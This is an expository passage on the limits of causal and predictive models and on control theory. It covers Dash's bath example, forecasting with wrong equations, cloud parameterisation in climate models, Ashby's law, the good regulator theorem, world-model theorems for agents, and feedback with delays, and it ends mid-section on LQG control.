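Some equilibrium models are wrong even about where the system settles after an intervention. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) proves that intervening on a model that changes over time and then letting it settle can give a different result from working out the equilibrium model first and then intervening on that. People often use the second procedure, although a real intervention disturbs the system, which then settles again, as in the first.

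One of Dash's examples is a bath with the tap running and the drain open, which comes from Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. Suppose water flows in at 12 litres a minute. In suitable units, the pressure at the drain equals gravity times depth, gravity is 1, and the outflow is 0.6 times the pressure. The water rises until it flows out as fast as it flows in, which happens at a depth of 20 cm. At equilibrium:

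outflow = inflow  
outflow = drain size × pressure  
pressure = gravity × depth

Simon's method for finding a causal order in equations like these is to solve them one at a time. The inflow determines the outflow. The outflow and the drain size then determine the pressure, and the pressure and gravity determine the depth. In this order, depth does not affect any of the other variables.

This correctly predicts some surprising effects. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow rises to 24 litres a minute at first, but the water then settles at a depth of 10 cm and the outflow returns to 12. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) discusses moving the bath to the Moon. Gravity there is about a sixth of Earth's, so in a tall enough bath the water would settle at 120 cm, with the same pressure at the drain as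 before.

For other interventions, the order gives the wrong answer:

| Action | Prediction from the equilibrium order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Double the drain size | Depth settles at 10 cm, outflow at 12 | The same |
| Hold the depth at 30 cm with a hose | Outflow stays at 12 | Outflow rises to 18 |
| Hold the outflow at 10 with a pump | Depth falls to 16.7 cm | The bath overflows |

In the second row, deeper water means more pressure, so more water flows out and the hose has to supply the extra 6 litres a minute. In the third row, 12 litres a minute come in and only 10 go out, so there is no equilibrium. Dash shows that a class of models has variables like this, which make the system unstable when manipulated, and argues that such models are common. All of them contain feedback when written out over time, although Dash does not prove that feedback is necessary or sufficient for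 the two procedures to disagree.

Blom and colleagues attribute the problem to a difference in which equation the intervention replaces. When a hose holds the depth at 30 cm, the outflow through the drain no longer has to equal the inflow from the tap, so the intervention removes the first equation. In the equilibrium order, depth is the result of the third equation, so setting the depth removes that equation instead. To do this physically, an experimenter would have to adjust the effective gravity, for example by accelerating the whole bath downwards, until water 30 cm deep produced the same pressure as 20 cm normally does. The outflow would then stay at 12, as predicted. "Set the depth to 30 cm" is therefore ambiguous, and a graph that contains only the variables doesn't show which equation the intervention replaces.

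One remedy is to keep track of which variable's rate of change each equilibrium equation came from. "Outflow = inflow" is the condition for the depth to stop changing, so an intervention on depth should replace it. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) builds equilibrium models this way for systems that settle into a single state. For the bath, this gives the correct outflow of 18 when a hose holds the depth constant. For the pump, it leaves the equations "outflow = 10" and "outflow = inflow". These contradict each other when the inflow is 12, which is correct because the bath can't settle.

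The bath also falls outside the theorem about the shops. If the flows don't change, its depth next minute equals its depth now, so a = 1 and the formula for the settled value would require dividing by zero. Dash's result is therefore consistent with *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), which describes a class of systems for which the order of intervening and settling makes no difference.

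The remedy requires knowing how the system changes over time. A researcher who measured only baths that had already settled could learn that outflow is unrelated to drain size, but not which equation governs the depth. The correct causal structure also depends on the time scale of the measurements. In simulations of the bath, Dash found four such structures and recovered each in turn from the data by varying the time step.

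Some systems don't fit a structural causal model of equilibrium because their equilibrium depends on their initial state. If a pipe connects two identical tanks, their water levels become equal, but we need to know the total amount of water at the start to work out what that level is. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) proposes a broader type of model that can include constraints set by the initial state, and proves that it can represent the effects of interventions at equilibrium as long as the system has a unique solution under each intervention.

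### Errors in the starting state and in the equations

A forecast can fail because the measurements of the starting state are inexact or because the equations are wrong. In a chaotic system, small errors in these measurements grow quickly until the forecast is useless, though better measurements delay this. If the equations are wrong, even perfect measurements won't fix the forecast.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate the difference with a population of fish in a pond. Let x be the population as a fraction of its maximum. The forecaster's model is the logistic equation, a standard model of a population that grows when it is small and collapses when it gets too large:

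next x = 4·x(1 − x)

The true equation is slightly different. In its simplest form, it is

next x = 3.92·x(1 − x) + 0.32·x²(1 − x)²

From the same starting point, the two equations never differ by more than 0.005 after one step. We can compare the effect of using the wrong equation with the effect of a small error in the starting population:

| Generation | Model, starting at 0.3 | Model, starting at 0.3001 | True equation, starting at 0.3 |
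|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.347 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.146 | 0.339 |

Forecasters usually deal with uncertainty about the starting state by running the model from many possible starting points and turning the results into probabilities. If the model's equation is right, these probabilities are a good measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

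Forecasting probabilities by running a model from many starting points can fail badly when the model's equation is wrong. Suppose a forecaster knows that the population is within 0.0001 of 0.3. After four generations, the model gives a range from 0.0220 to 0.0230 for all those starting points. Under the true equation, the range is roughly 0.0248 to 0.0259. The two ranges don't overlap, so the forecaster assigns a probability of zero to everything that could really happen. Running the model from a million more starting points would only estimate the wrong range more precisely. Frigg and his co-authors show that someone who offers bets at odds based on such a model can quickly go bankrupt. They argue that this problem casts doubt on detailed probability forecasts from non-linear models in general, including climate models.

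Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) dispute that conclusion in *An antidote for hawkmoths*. The "hawkmoth effect" is extreme sensitivity to small errors in a model's equations, named by analogy with the butterfly effect, which concerns errors in the starting state. They argue that neither one example nor the structural stability theorems its defenders cite show that the effect is common. A system is structurally unstable if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can make it behave in a qualitatively different way. But most small changes might not do this, and the difference might be small or slow to appear.

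The reply seems right that the pond shows only that a tiny structural error can ruin a probability forecast, not that it usually will. The damage also depends on what someone wants to predict. A climate scientist doesn't try to forecast the weather on a particular day in 2080, and an average over decades may be much less sensitive to such errors than the pond's population in generation 12. But this doesn't justify confidence in any particular model, so forecasters have to test how much their answers change when they alter the equations as well as the starting state.

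When a simplified model diverges from the true solution, it can be hard to tell whether the simplification or the instability of the system is responsible. Ma and colleagues simplified an equation with irregular, unstable solutions by keeping 16 of its 256 wave components. They trained a neural network to supply the effect of the other 240 from the recent history of the system, with an error of about 1%. The reduced model followed the true solution for 150 to 200 units of time, then diverged. Ma and colleagues could not say whether the 1% error or the instability of the equation contributed more. One way to find out would be to run the full equation twice from slightly different starting points. If those two runs stayed together for much longer than the reduced model stayed with either, the reduced model's equations would be the likely cause.

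### Clouds in climate models

Global climate models, for example, divide the atmosphere into cells that are typically around 100 km wide, while many clouds are less than a kilometre across. The models therefore can't represent each cloud, so they use formulas to estimate the combined effect of clouds from a cell's average temperature, humidity and wind, a method called parameterisation.

A cell's averages don't determine its cloud cover. Suppose the air in a cell has an average relative humidity of 90%, and clouds form at 100%. If the humidity is the same everywhere, there are no clouds. If half the cell is at 80% and the other half at 100%, the second half is cloudy. The two cases reflect very different amounts of sunlight, but they are the same state in the model unless it also tracks how much the humidity varies within the cell.

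There is also no clear gap between time scales. A small cloud may last for minutes, but thunderstorms can form clusters that last for a day and spread over hundreds of kilometres, wider than a cell. These clusters leave behind moist air that affects where the next clouds form, so the formulas may also need to account for earlier conditions.

Smaller cells help, but halving their width quadruples the number of columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long, so the model needs about eight times as much computation. Going from 100 km to 1 km would take about a million times as much. The low clouds that cover large parts of the oceans depend on air movements only tens of metres across, which even 1 km cells are too large to capture.

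The error matters because clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and warming changes both effects. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, and that the planet loses an extra 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. On those figures, the planet would warm by about 3.4°C (3.93 / 1.16) before the extra heat lost balanced the extra heat trapped.

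The second figure includes an estimate that changes in clouds trap an extra 0.42 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a 90% range from −0.10 to 0.94. If everything else stays the same, the climate warms by 2.3°C at the low end of that range and 6.1°C at the high end. The IPCC's overall 90% range was narrower, at 2 to 5°C, because it also used evidence from past climates and recorded warming. It still named clouds as the largest source of uncertainty about how the climate responds.

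Models differ about as widely. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) found that 27 models predicted between 1.8 and 5.6°C of warming for the same doubling of carbon dioxide. The average was higher than in the previous generation of models, mainly because the newer ones predicted a greater loss of low clouds outside the tropics as the climate warms.

Satellite measurements may help to rule out some of these models. Myhre, Hodnebrog, Loeb and Forster (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, compared models with observed changes in the energy the Earth absorbs and emits. Models that predict little warming did not match the observed trends. However, the satellite record covers only about two decades, and air pollution, which also affects clouds, changed over the same period. A model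 could also match the trend because two errors cancel, so a good match doesn't show that its cloud formulas are right.

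## How much control a limited model allows

A wrong prediction harms a controller only when it leads to the wrong action. A controller, such as a thermostat, a doctor or a central bank, chooses interventions to keep a system near a goal. The term for a controller in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, is "regulator".

Suppose a boiler has a single warning lamp, which comes on when the pressure is too high and also when it is too low. The operator should open a valve in the first case and close it in the second. The lamp is on, both faults are equally likely, and the operator has no other information. If the operator opens the valve with probability a, the probability of doing the right thing is

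½·a + ½·(1 − a) = ½

A more skilled operator would do no better. The best strategy is to choose, for each reading, the action most likely to be right. If high pressure causes 90% of alarms, the operator should always open the valve, and will be right 90% of the time. Merging two states limits a controller only if the states need different actions. If both faults called for shutting the boiler down, the operator would always be right despite the shared lamp.

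Better information doesn't always help. When both faults are equally likely, a gauge that is right 90% of the time raises the success rate from 50% to 90%. But if high pressure causes 90% of alarms, the same gauge doesn't raise the success rate. When it indicates low pressure, a real low-pressure fault and a misreading are equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so the operator does just as well by opening the valve every time.

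### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller can also fail because it has too few actions. In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states something can be in. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) summarises the law as saying that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. For example, a robot that fits four types of screw has to tell four situations apart and respond to each.

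The mathematical version is more precise. It assumes that the disturbance and the controller's response together determine the outcome, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose a river raises a reservoir by a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 6 each day, and the keeper, who knows the rise in advance, can release 0, 1 or 2 cm of water. The table gives the net change in the level:

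| Rise | Release 0 | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

No column contains the same number twice, so each response can bring only one of the six rises to any given level. Three responses can therefore bring at most three rises to the same level, and the six rises must lead to at least 6/3 = 2 different outcomes. The keeper can keep to this minimum by releasing 0, 1 and 2 cm for rises of 1, 2 and 3 cm, and again for rises of 4, 5 and 6 cm. The net change is then always 1 or 4 cm.

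This is the best case, because the keeper can tell all six rises apart. If a gauge showed only whether the rise was above 3 cm, the keeper could use only one response for each reading. By the law, the minimum would then be 6/2 = 3 outcomes, but with this sluice the keeper could do no better than four outcomes.

The result depends on how we count disturbances. If we measure the same rises in whole millimetres, there are 51 of them, from 10 to 60, and three responses leave at least 17 outcomes. If the keeper only cares whether the level rises by more than 4 cm and causes a flood, there are two outcomes, and releasing 2 cm every day prevents a flood whichever of these rises occurs. The assumption about different outcomes no longer holds, so the law doesn't require any variety in the keeper's responses. Gershenson cites Yaneer Bar-Yam's related point that complexity depends on the scale of description.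 For control, it is sensible to count two disturbances as different only if no single response deals acceptably with both.

If Ashby's assumptions hold and each regulator state allows one response, a regulator with three states can't hold the outcome constant when it faces a system with six. Loose statements of Ashby's law can hide this limit. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) correctly consider this mismatch compatible with the law, but compatibility doesn't mean full control. They also treat a regulator with 20 states facing a system with three as having too many. Ashby's inequality sets no upper limit, because a regulator can leave responses unused, though extra options might make it harder to train.

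### What a bit of information is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a similar limit in terms of bits. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's state, which determines its action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left-hand side is the entropy that the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any single action can remove without feedback, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. Each bit of information about the system therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

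The proof starts from the average uncertainty about the state after a measurement, which is H(X) − I(X; C). Any action the controller then takes can remove at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller chose is, on average, at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does.

A turntable with eight equally likely positions has 3 bits of entropy. The controller can rotate it by any number of steps. Without a measurement, rotation removes no entropy because it moves different positions to different positions, so ΔH_open = 0. A sensor that shows whether the turntable is in positions 1–4 or 5–8 provides 1 bit, which lets the controller remove at most 1 bit of entropy. The final entropy is therefore at least 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 bits. The controller reaches this limit by moving positions 5–8 back four steps, which leaves four equally likely positions.

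If the goal is to reach position 1, the best success rate with this sensor is 1/4, compared with 1/8 without it, because for each of the two readings the controller can bring only one starting position to the target. A sensor that detects only position 8 provides just 0.54 bits but also allows a success rate of 1/4, because the controller can move the turntable from position 8 to position 1 when the sensor detects it and otherwise do nothing. So the number of bits doesn't determine how often a controller succeeds.

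A different actuator can remove the need for information. If the turntable has a mechanical stop at position 1, the controller can push the turntable until it hits the stop. This one action removes all 3 bits of uncertainty about the position, wherever the turntable started.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), defines ΔH_open as the maximum over all possible starting distributions. Suppose an action merges positions 5 and 6 and leaves the others unchanged. If all eight positions are equally likely, the action removes only 0.25 bits. But if a sensor shows that the turntable is in position 5 or 6, the same action removes a full bit. Using 0.25 bits for ΔH_open would therefore make the limit too strict.

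Controllers often gain less than the bound allows. In the boiler where high pressure causes 90% of alarms, the gauge provides about 0.21 bits of information about the fault, but the operator identifies the fault correctly 90% of the time with or without the gauge.

The bound also applies to chaotic systems. In the model pond where next x = 4x(1 − x), a small error near x = 0.75 doubles each generation. A controller whose actions cannot slow this growth needs at least 1 bit of new information per generation to keep the uncertainty from growing. To hold the population within a band 0.01 wide, the controller has to measure the population to within 0.005. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a similar equation with a controller that held the value steady for 100 steps. The irregular motion returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

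Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control, so a strategy that leaves less entropy isn't always better. If all six rises are equally likely, the reservoir keeper's two-outcome strategy leaves 1 bit of entropy and an average net rise of 2.5 cm. A keeper who wants the level to change as little as possible would do better to release the whole rise when it is 1 or 2 cm, and 2 cm otherwise. This lowers the average net rise to about 1.7 cm but leaves five possible outcomes, with an entropy of 2.25 bits.

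The bound covers a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. That version guarantees only that some strategies obey the limit, because it leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the one-step analysis from entropy to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target.

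### The good regulator theorem

So far the controller has needed information about the current state and a suitable action for it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), Roger Conant and Ashby made the stronger claim that it also has to be a model of the system. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The system has several possible states with fixed probabilities.
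2. The regulator can make its action depend on the state, possibly with some randomness.
3. The state and the action together determine the outcome.
4. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.
5. A regulator is simple if it doesn't randomise unnecessarily.

The conclusion is that a regulator that is both good and simple always takes the same action in the same state.

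Suppose that in one state a regulator tosses a coin to choose between two actions with different outcomes. Across all states, outcome 1 has a probability of 0.6 and outcome 2 a probability of 0.4, and the coin toss contributes 0.1 to each. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to outcome 1, the probabilities would become 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy of the outcomes would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A good regulator therefore randomises only between actions with the same outcome. Since this randomness doesn't affect the outcome, a simple regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

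"Model" here means a rule that assigns an action to each state. The keeper's two-outcome strategy is an example:

| Rise | Release |
|---|---|
| 1 or 4 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 or 5 cm | 1 cm |
| 3 or 6 cm | 2 cm |

This table is a model of the river in the theorem's sense, but we can't use it to predict tomorrow's rise or the effect of a higher dam, or even to work out today's rise from the release. In their summary, Conant and Ashby call the regulator "isomorphic" to the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one correspondence, but the theorem allows several states, or even all of them, to share an action. For example, a device that always pushes the turntable against its stop is a good and simple regulator, so it counts as a model of the turntable although it does the same thing in every state.

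The slogan also leaves out the word "simple", but a good regulator only has to follow a fixed rule if it is also simple. And the regulator in the theorem can respond to the system's actual state, so it doesn't have to infer anything from incomplete evidence, which is the usual reason for building a model. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result correct but trivial. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* describes it as worth knowing, but says people disagree about whether the original paper shows what its title claims. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that the paper "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen".

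### How later authors repaired it

Wentworth proposed conditions under which a regulator does have to build an internal model. His main idea is an information bottleneck, in which the regulator must store information in a limited memory before it receives the input that determines what the information will be needed for.

Suppose the day keeper at a reservoir studies weather reports and leaves a note for the night keeper, who has no other information about the weather. If the night keeper's only job is to choose between opening and closing the sluice, the note can just say which to do. Now suppose the job changes every night, and the night keeper learns what it is only after the day keeper has left. On one night, opening the sluice costs £550 and a flood would cost £1,000, so opening is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 55%. On another night, opening costs £200, so the threshold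 is 20%.

A note that used the same words for a 50% and a 60% risk would lead to a wrong decision on the first night. If there are enough possible jobs, any two different probabilities require different actions in at least one of them. So the shortest note that always leads to the best decision must give the probability itself. Such a note is a model in the ordinary sense, because it represents the likely states of the river and the night keeper can use it for many purposes.

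In Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, a regulator needs a model because it has to handle different jobs, so the result doesn't apply to a regulator with one fixed job. The result also requires the regulator to make the best possible decisions with the smallest sufficient memory, and real controllers rarely meet either standard exactly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on one of Wentworth's variants and drops the premise that ruled out partly random outcomes.

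Researchers in artificial life, who simulate or build simple lifelike systems, have produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) respond by proving that when an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its environment. This theorem covers more cases than the original, but the model is now part of an observer's interpretation, so the theorem is weaker evidence that the agent contains anything like the day keeper's note.

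### Agents that adapt to changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) relates an agent's need for a model to how well it copes with change. The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment, which is a Bayesian network with causal arrows. Someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, including ones the agent can't observe. Before deciding, the agent learns which intervention took place. If it makes the best decision after every intervention, its decisions are almost always enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff.

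For example, a grower has to decide whether to order pots for some seedlings. Her payoff is 1 if she orders and the seedlings survive, or if she doesn't order and they die. Otherwise it is 0. If someone turns on a heater, the seedlings survive with probability 0.8. We don't know this number, but the grower acts as if she knows it.

Suppose we tell her that someone will turn on the heater with probability q and otherwise throw the seedlings away. The seedlings then survive with probability 0.8·q, so she should order pots if 0.8·q is more than 0.5. As we raise q, her decision changes at q = 0.625, which lets us calculate the survival rate with the heater as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole model.

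Agents are rarely perfect, so the analysis also covers an agent whose regret is at most δ. Regret is the difference in average payoff between the best decision and the agent's decision. A grower with a regret of up to 0.05 might change her decision anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so our estimate of the survival rate could range from 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the permitted regret roughly halves that range. In the general theorem, too, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be impossible to detect from an imperfect agent's decisions.

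The converse also holds. An agent with a slightly wrong causal model can make decisions whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

The assumptions are demanding:

- **Every variable:** The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model.
- **Known changes:** Someone tells the agent what has changed. They argue that this strengthens the result, since coping with unknown changes is at least as hard.
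- **No influence on the environment:** The agent's decision can't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This excludes most control problems, including the boiler and the reservoir. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to them but haven't shown it.

The theorem describes what a successful agent must have learned, but doesn't show that anyone can train one. It is therefore also compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations generally don't determine the effects of interventions. If an agent's training data fit several causal models that require different decisions, the agent can't reliably make the right decision after every intervention.

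### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. The agent has to pursue many different goals within the environment, rather than cope with changes to it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "collect the parcel, deliver it, then recharge", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if it achieves every goal of depth n or less at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

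They prove that we can then estimate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Failure rate | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5, so the error bound of 0.75 is uninformative. But even an agent that mostly fails must encode fairly accurate probabilities if its guarantee covers long enough goals. When the failure rate δ is very small and the goal length n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

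The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes. We offer it two ways to succeed: turn left first and have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and have it open more than k times. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect robot switches from right to left at about k = 70, which gives us the door's probability of opening. A poor robot can switch only slightly earlier or later. The door opens more than 80 times in only about 1% of attempts, so a robot that turned right at k = 80 would succeed far less than a tenth as often as the best one, which even a failure rate of 90% doesn't allow.

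For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015 with a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 100. The agent can therefore meet its guarantee without encoding that the event is possible, which is a serious gap if the event is a disaster.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. It only has to choose the best action for now, and the same action can be best under very different probabilities.

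The knowledge in the extracted model comes from the agent's policy, the rule that turns histories and goals into actions. The policy is the extraction procedure's only input, and the procedure is the same for every agent. With untrained language models, by contrast, the most complicated abstraction maps supplied the knowledge themselves. However, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan.

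Another objection, made in *World Models in Pieces* (2026), is that no real agent is equally good at every goal. The paper instead derives guarantees for each transition separately, based on the goals that the agent handles well. Richens and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. Their proof needs only a small set of goals, and they also ran an experiment in a very small random environment, with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Encouragingly, the average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

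The agents in the two theorems need different kinds of knowledge. Suppose an agent can see both the air pressure and a barometer's needle, but can't move the needle without changing the pressure. It can achieve all its goals by knowing how its actions change the two together, without knowing which causes the other. An agent that has to cope with someone pushing the needle does need to know which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

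Their theorem also assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities and a state the agent can fully observe. The boiler operator with one lamp can't observe the boiler's full state. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what such an agent would have to learn about the hidden variables to be equally flexible.

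## How feedback and caution compensate for model error

The theorems about general agents apply to controllers that must pursue many goals or cope with many changes. A controller with one fixed goal can often succeed with a much cruder model if it uses feedback, which means measuring the results of its actions and adjusting its next actions to correct errors. Feedback is the best reply to pessimism about control, because a controller that uses it can do without much of the knowledge that a coarse model loses.

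A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a target temperature and off when it is warmer. It needs no information about the insulation or the weather.

A heater with adjustable power shows how much this helps. Suppose the target is 20°C, it is 10°C outside, and each kilowatt of heat keeps the room 5°C warmer than the outside air. Someone who trusts these figures can set the heater to 2 kW and leave it there. Proportional control instead supplies heat in proportion to the error, for example 2 kW for every degree below the target. Integral control keeps raising the power for as long as the room is too cold, and keeps lowering it for as long as the room is too warm. The table shows where the temperature settles:

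| Method | The figures are right | Each kilowatt adds only 4°C | It is 5°C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2 kW | 20°C | 18°C | 15°C |
| Proportional control | 19.1°C | 18.9°C | 18.6°C |
| Integral control | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |

Proportional control divides the error of an unheated room by 1 + L, where L is the power added per degree of error (2 kW) times the warming per kilowatt (5°C). L is therefore 10, and the original error of 10°C shrinks to 10/11, or about 0.9°C. Integral control removes the error completely because it keeps adjusting the power until the error is zero.

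Car makers use the same method for cruise control. In an example from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008), a proportional-integral controller takes a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about 5 seconds, whether it weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kg.

In *Control Theory Tutorial*, Frank tested a feedback controller on a system whose slowest part took ten times as long to respond as the design assumed. The controller still reached the target, although it overshot further and took longer to settle. Frank also added a filter that used the assumed model to adjust the target signal in advance. The filter clearly improved the response of the system it was designed for, but hardly changed that of the altered one.

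Feedback still depends on some causal knowledge. The designer of a thermostat has to know whether its signal makes the room warmer or colder, since a thermostat wired backwards would make every error worse. The heater also has to be powerful enough to reach the target temperature. And feedback corrects only what the sensor measures, so a doctor who adjusts a drug until total cholesterol reaches its target may still be raising the harmful kind.

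Feedback barely reduces the effect of sensor errors. If the thermometer reads 1°C too high, proportional control leaves the room about 0.9°C colder than it would otherwise have been, and integral control leaves it 1°C too cold. Frank shows that, in general, reducing the effect of outside disturbances increases the effect of sensor errors. Feedback multiplies the first by 1/(1 + L) and the second by L/(1 + L), and these fractions always add up to 1. Designers can still reduce the effect of disturbances at low frequencies and of sensor errors at high ones, which helps when disturbances are slow and sensor noise is fast.

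Feedback also acts only after an error has occurred. This is acceptable when a room is slightly cold for ten minutes, but not when a dam must never overflow.

### What a perfect controller has to represent

Integral control removes the error when the outside temperature is constant, but not when it keeps changing. Suppose the outside temperature falls by 1°C every hour, and the controller raises the power by 0.4 kW per hour for each degree of error. If the room responds quickly to the heater, it will stay 0.5°C too cold. At that error, the power rises by 0.2 kW per hour, which is just enough to offset the 1°C hourly drop outside. A controller could remove the error by also storing the rate at which the power has to rise. For a regular daily cycle, it would need a component that oscillates once every 24 hours.

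The internal model principle generalises this. Francis and Wonham (1975) proved it in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* for linear systems that must keep working when some of their parameters change slightly. Such a system needs feedback from the variable it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of how the outside signals change, meaning the targets it has to follow and the disturbances it has to cancel.

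When a heating controller regulates temperature perfectly, the error is zero, so the controller gets no new information from the sensor. It still has to vary the heat to offset the weather, so it has to generate that pattern itself. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) proves a version of this result for systems with a finite number of states, linear or not. The proof assumes that the system settles into perfect regulation from any starting state, and that the controller's behaviour during perfect regulation is enough to identify the state of the outside world.

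This is a model in a stronger sense than in Conant and Ashby's theorem, where a table of responses was enough, because it can continue a pattern without further input. But it represents only the weather, so the controller can still be wrong about the room's insulation. The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. A controller that is allowed to be half a degree off doesn't need an internal model, and Wonham notes that feedback alone can make the error small if the correction is strong enough.

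### A one-second delay

Strong corrections can be dangerous. Let x be the difference between a quantity and its target, and suppose a controller corrects it at a rate proportional to the error:

dx/dt = −k·x

The number k is the gain. With a gain of 0.5 per second, an error of 1 unit shrinks at first by half a unit per second. The error at time t is x = x₀·e^(−kt), where x₀ is the starting error. It shrinks toward zero for every positive k, and faster when k is larger.

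Now suppose the measurement arrives one second late. The controller then responds to the error as it was a second ago:

dx/dt at time t = −k·x(t − 1)

We can find the gain k at which this stops working by looking for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. If x = cos(ωt), its rate of change is −ω·sin(ωt), while the delayed correction is −k·cos(ωt − ω). The two are equal if ω = π/2 and k = π/2, or about 1.57. Each full swing then takes four seconds, so the measurement is a quarter of a swing late. The correction is therefore strongest as the quantity reaches its target, which pushes it past.

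In a feedback loop with a delay, the error's behaviour depends only on the gain multiplied by the delay (Haskovec 2020, *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*). If this product is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the error shrinks without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the error swings back and forth but dies away. Above 1.57, the swings grow.

The table assumes that the error had been constant before the controller was switched on:

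| Gain k | Error left after 4 seconds, no delay | What happens with a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | No overshoot, with 17% left after 4 seconds |
| 1 | 2% | Overshoots by 50% of the original error, then by 24%, then by 11% |
| 2 | 0.03% | Overshoots by 150%, then by 208%, then by 287% |

A modeller who omits the delay can't see this limit, since every positive gain is stable in their model. A test with a gain of 0.3 wouldn't reveal it either. The error would disappear smoothly, and faster than the model predicts, because the controller responds to an older and larger error. The modeller might then raise the gain to 2 to get a better result.

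If the delay varies, knowing its average is enough to set a safe limit. Bernard and Crauste (2014) prove in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* that a system of this kind is stable with spread-out delays whenever it is stable with a fixed delay equal to their average.

Designers can also compensate for a delay by predicting what the late measurement will show. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly before the room reaches its target, because heat is still on its way. Frank describes a more elaborate method, the Smith predictor, which calculates the current output from a model of the system and its delay. This allows a faster response but brings back some of the model dependence that feedback had removed.

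### Optimal for the wrong model

In the 1970s, control engineers had a standard method for designing the best controller for a given model, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. If the system was linear and the noise was normally distributed, they could calculate the controller that minimized the average weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort.

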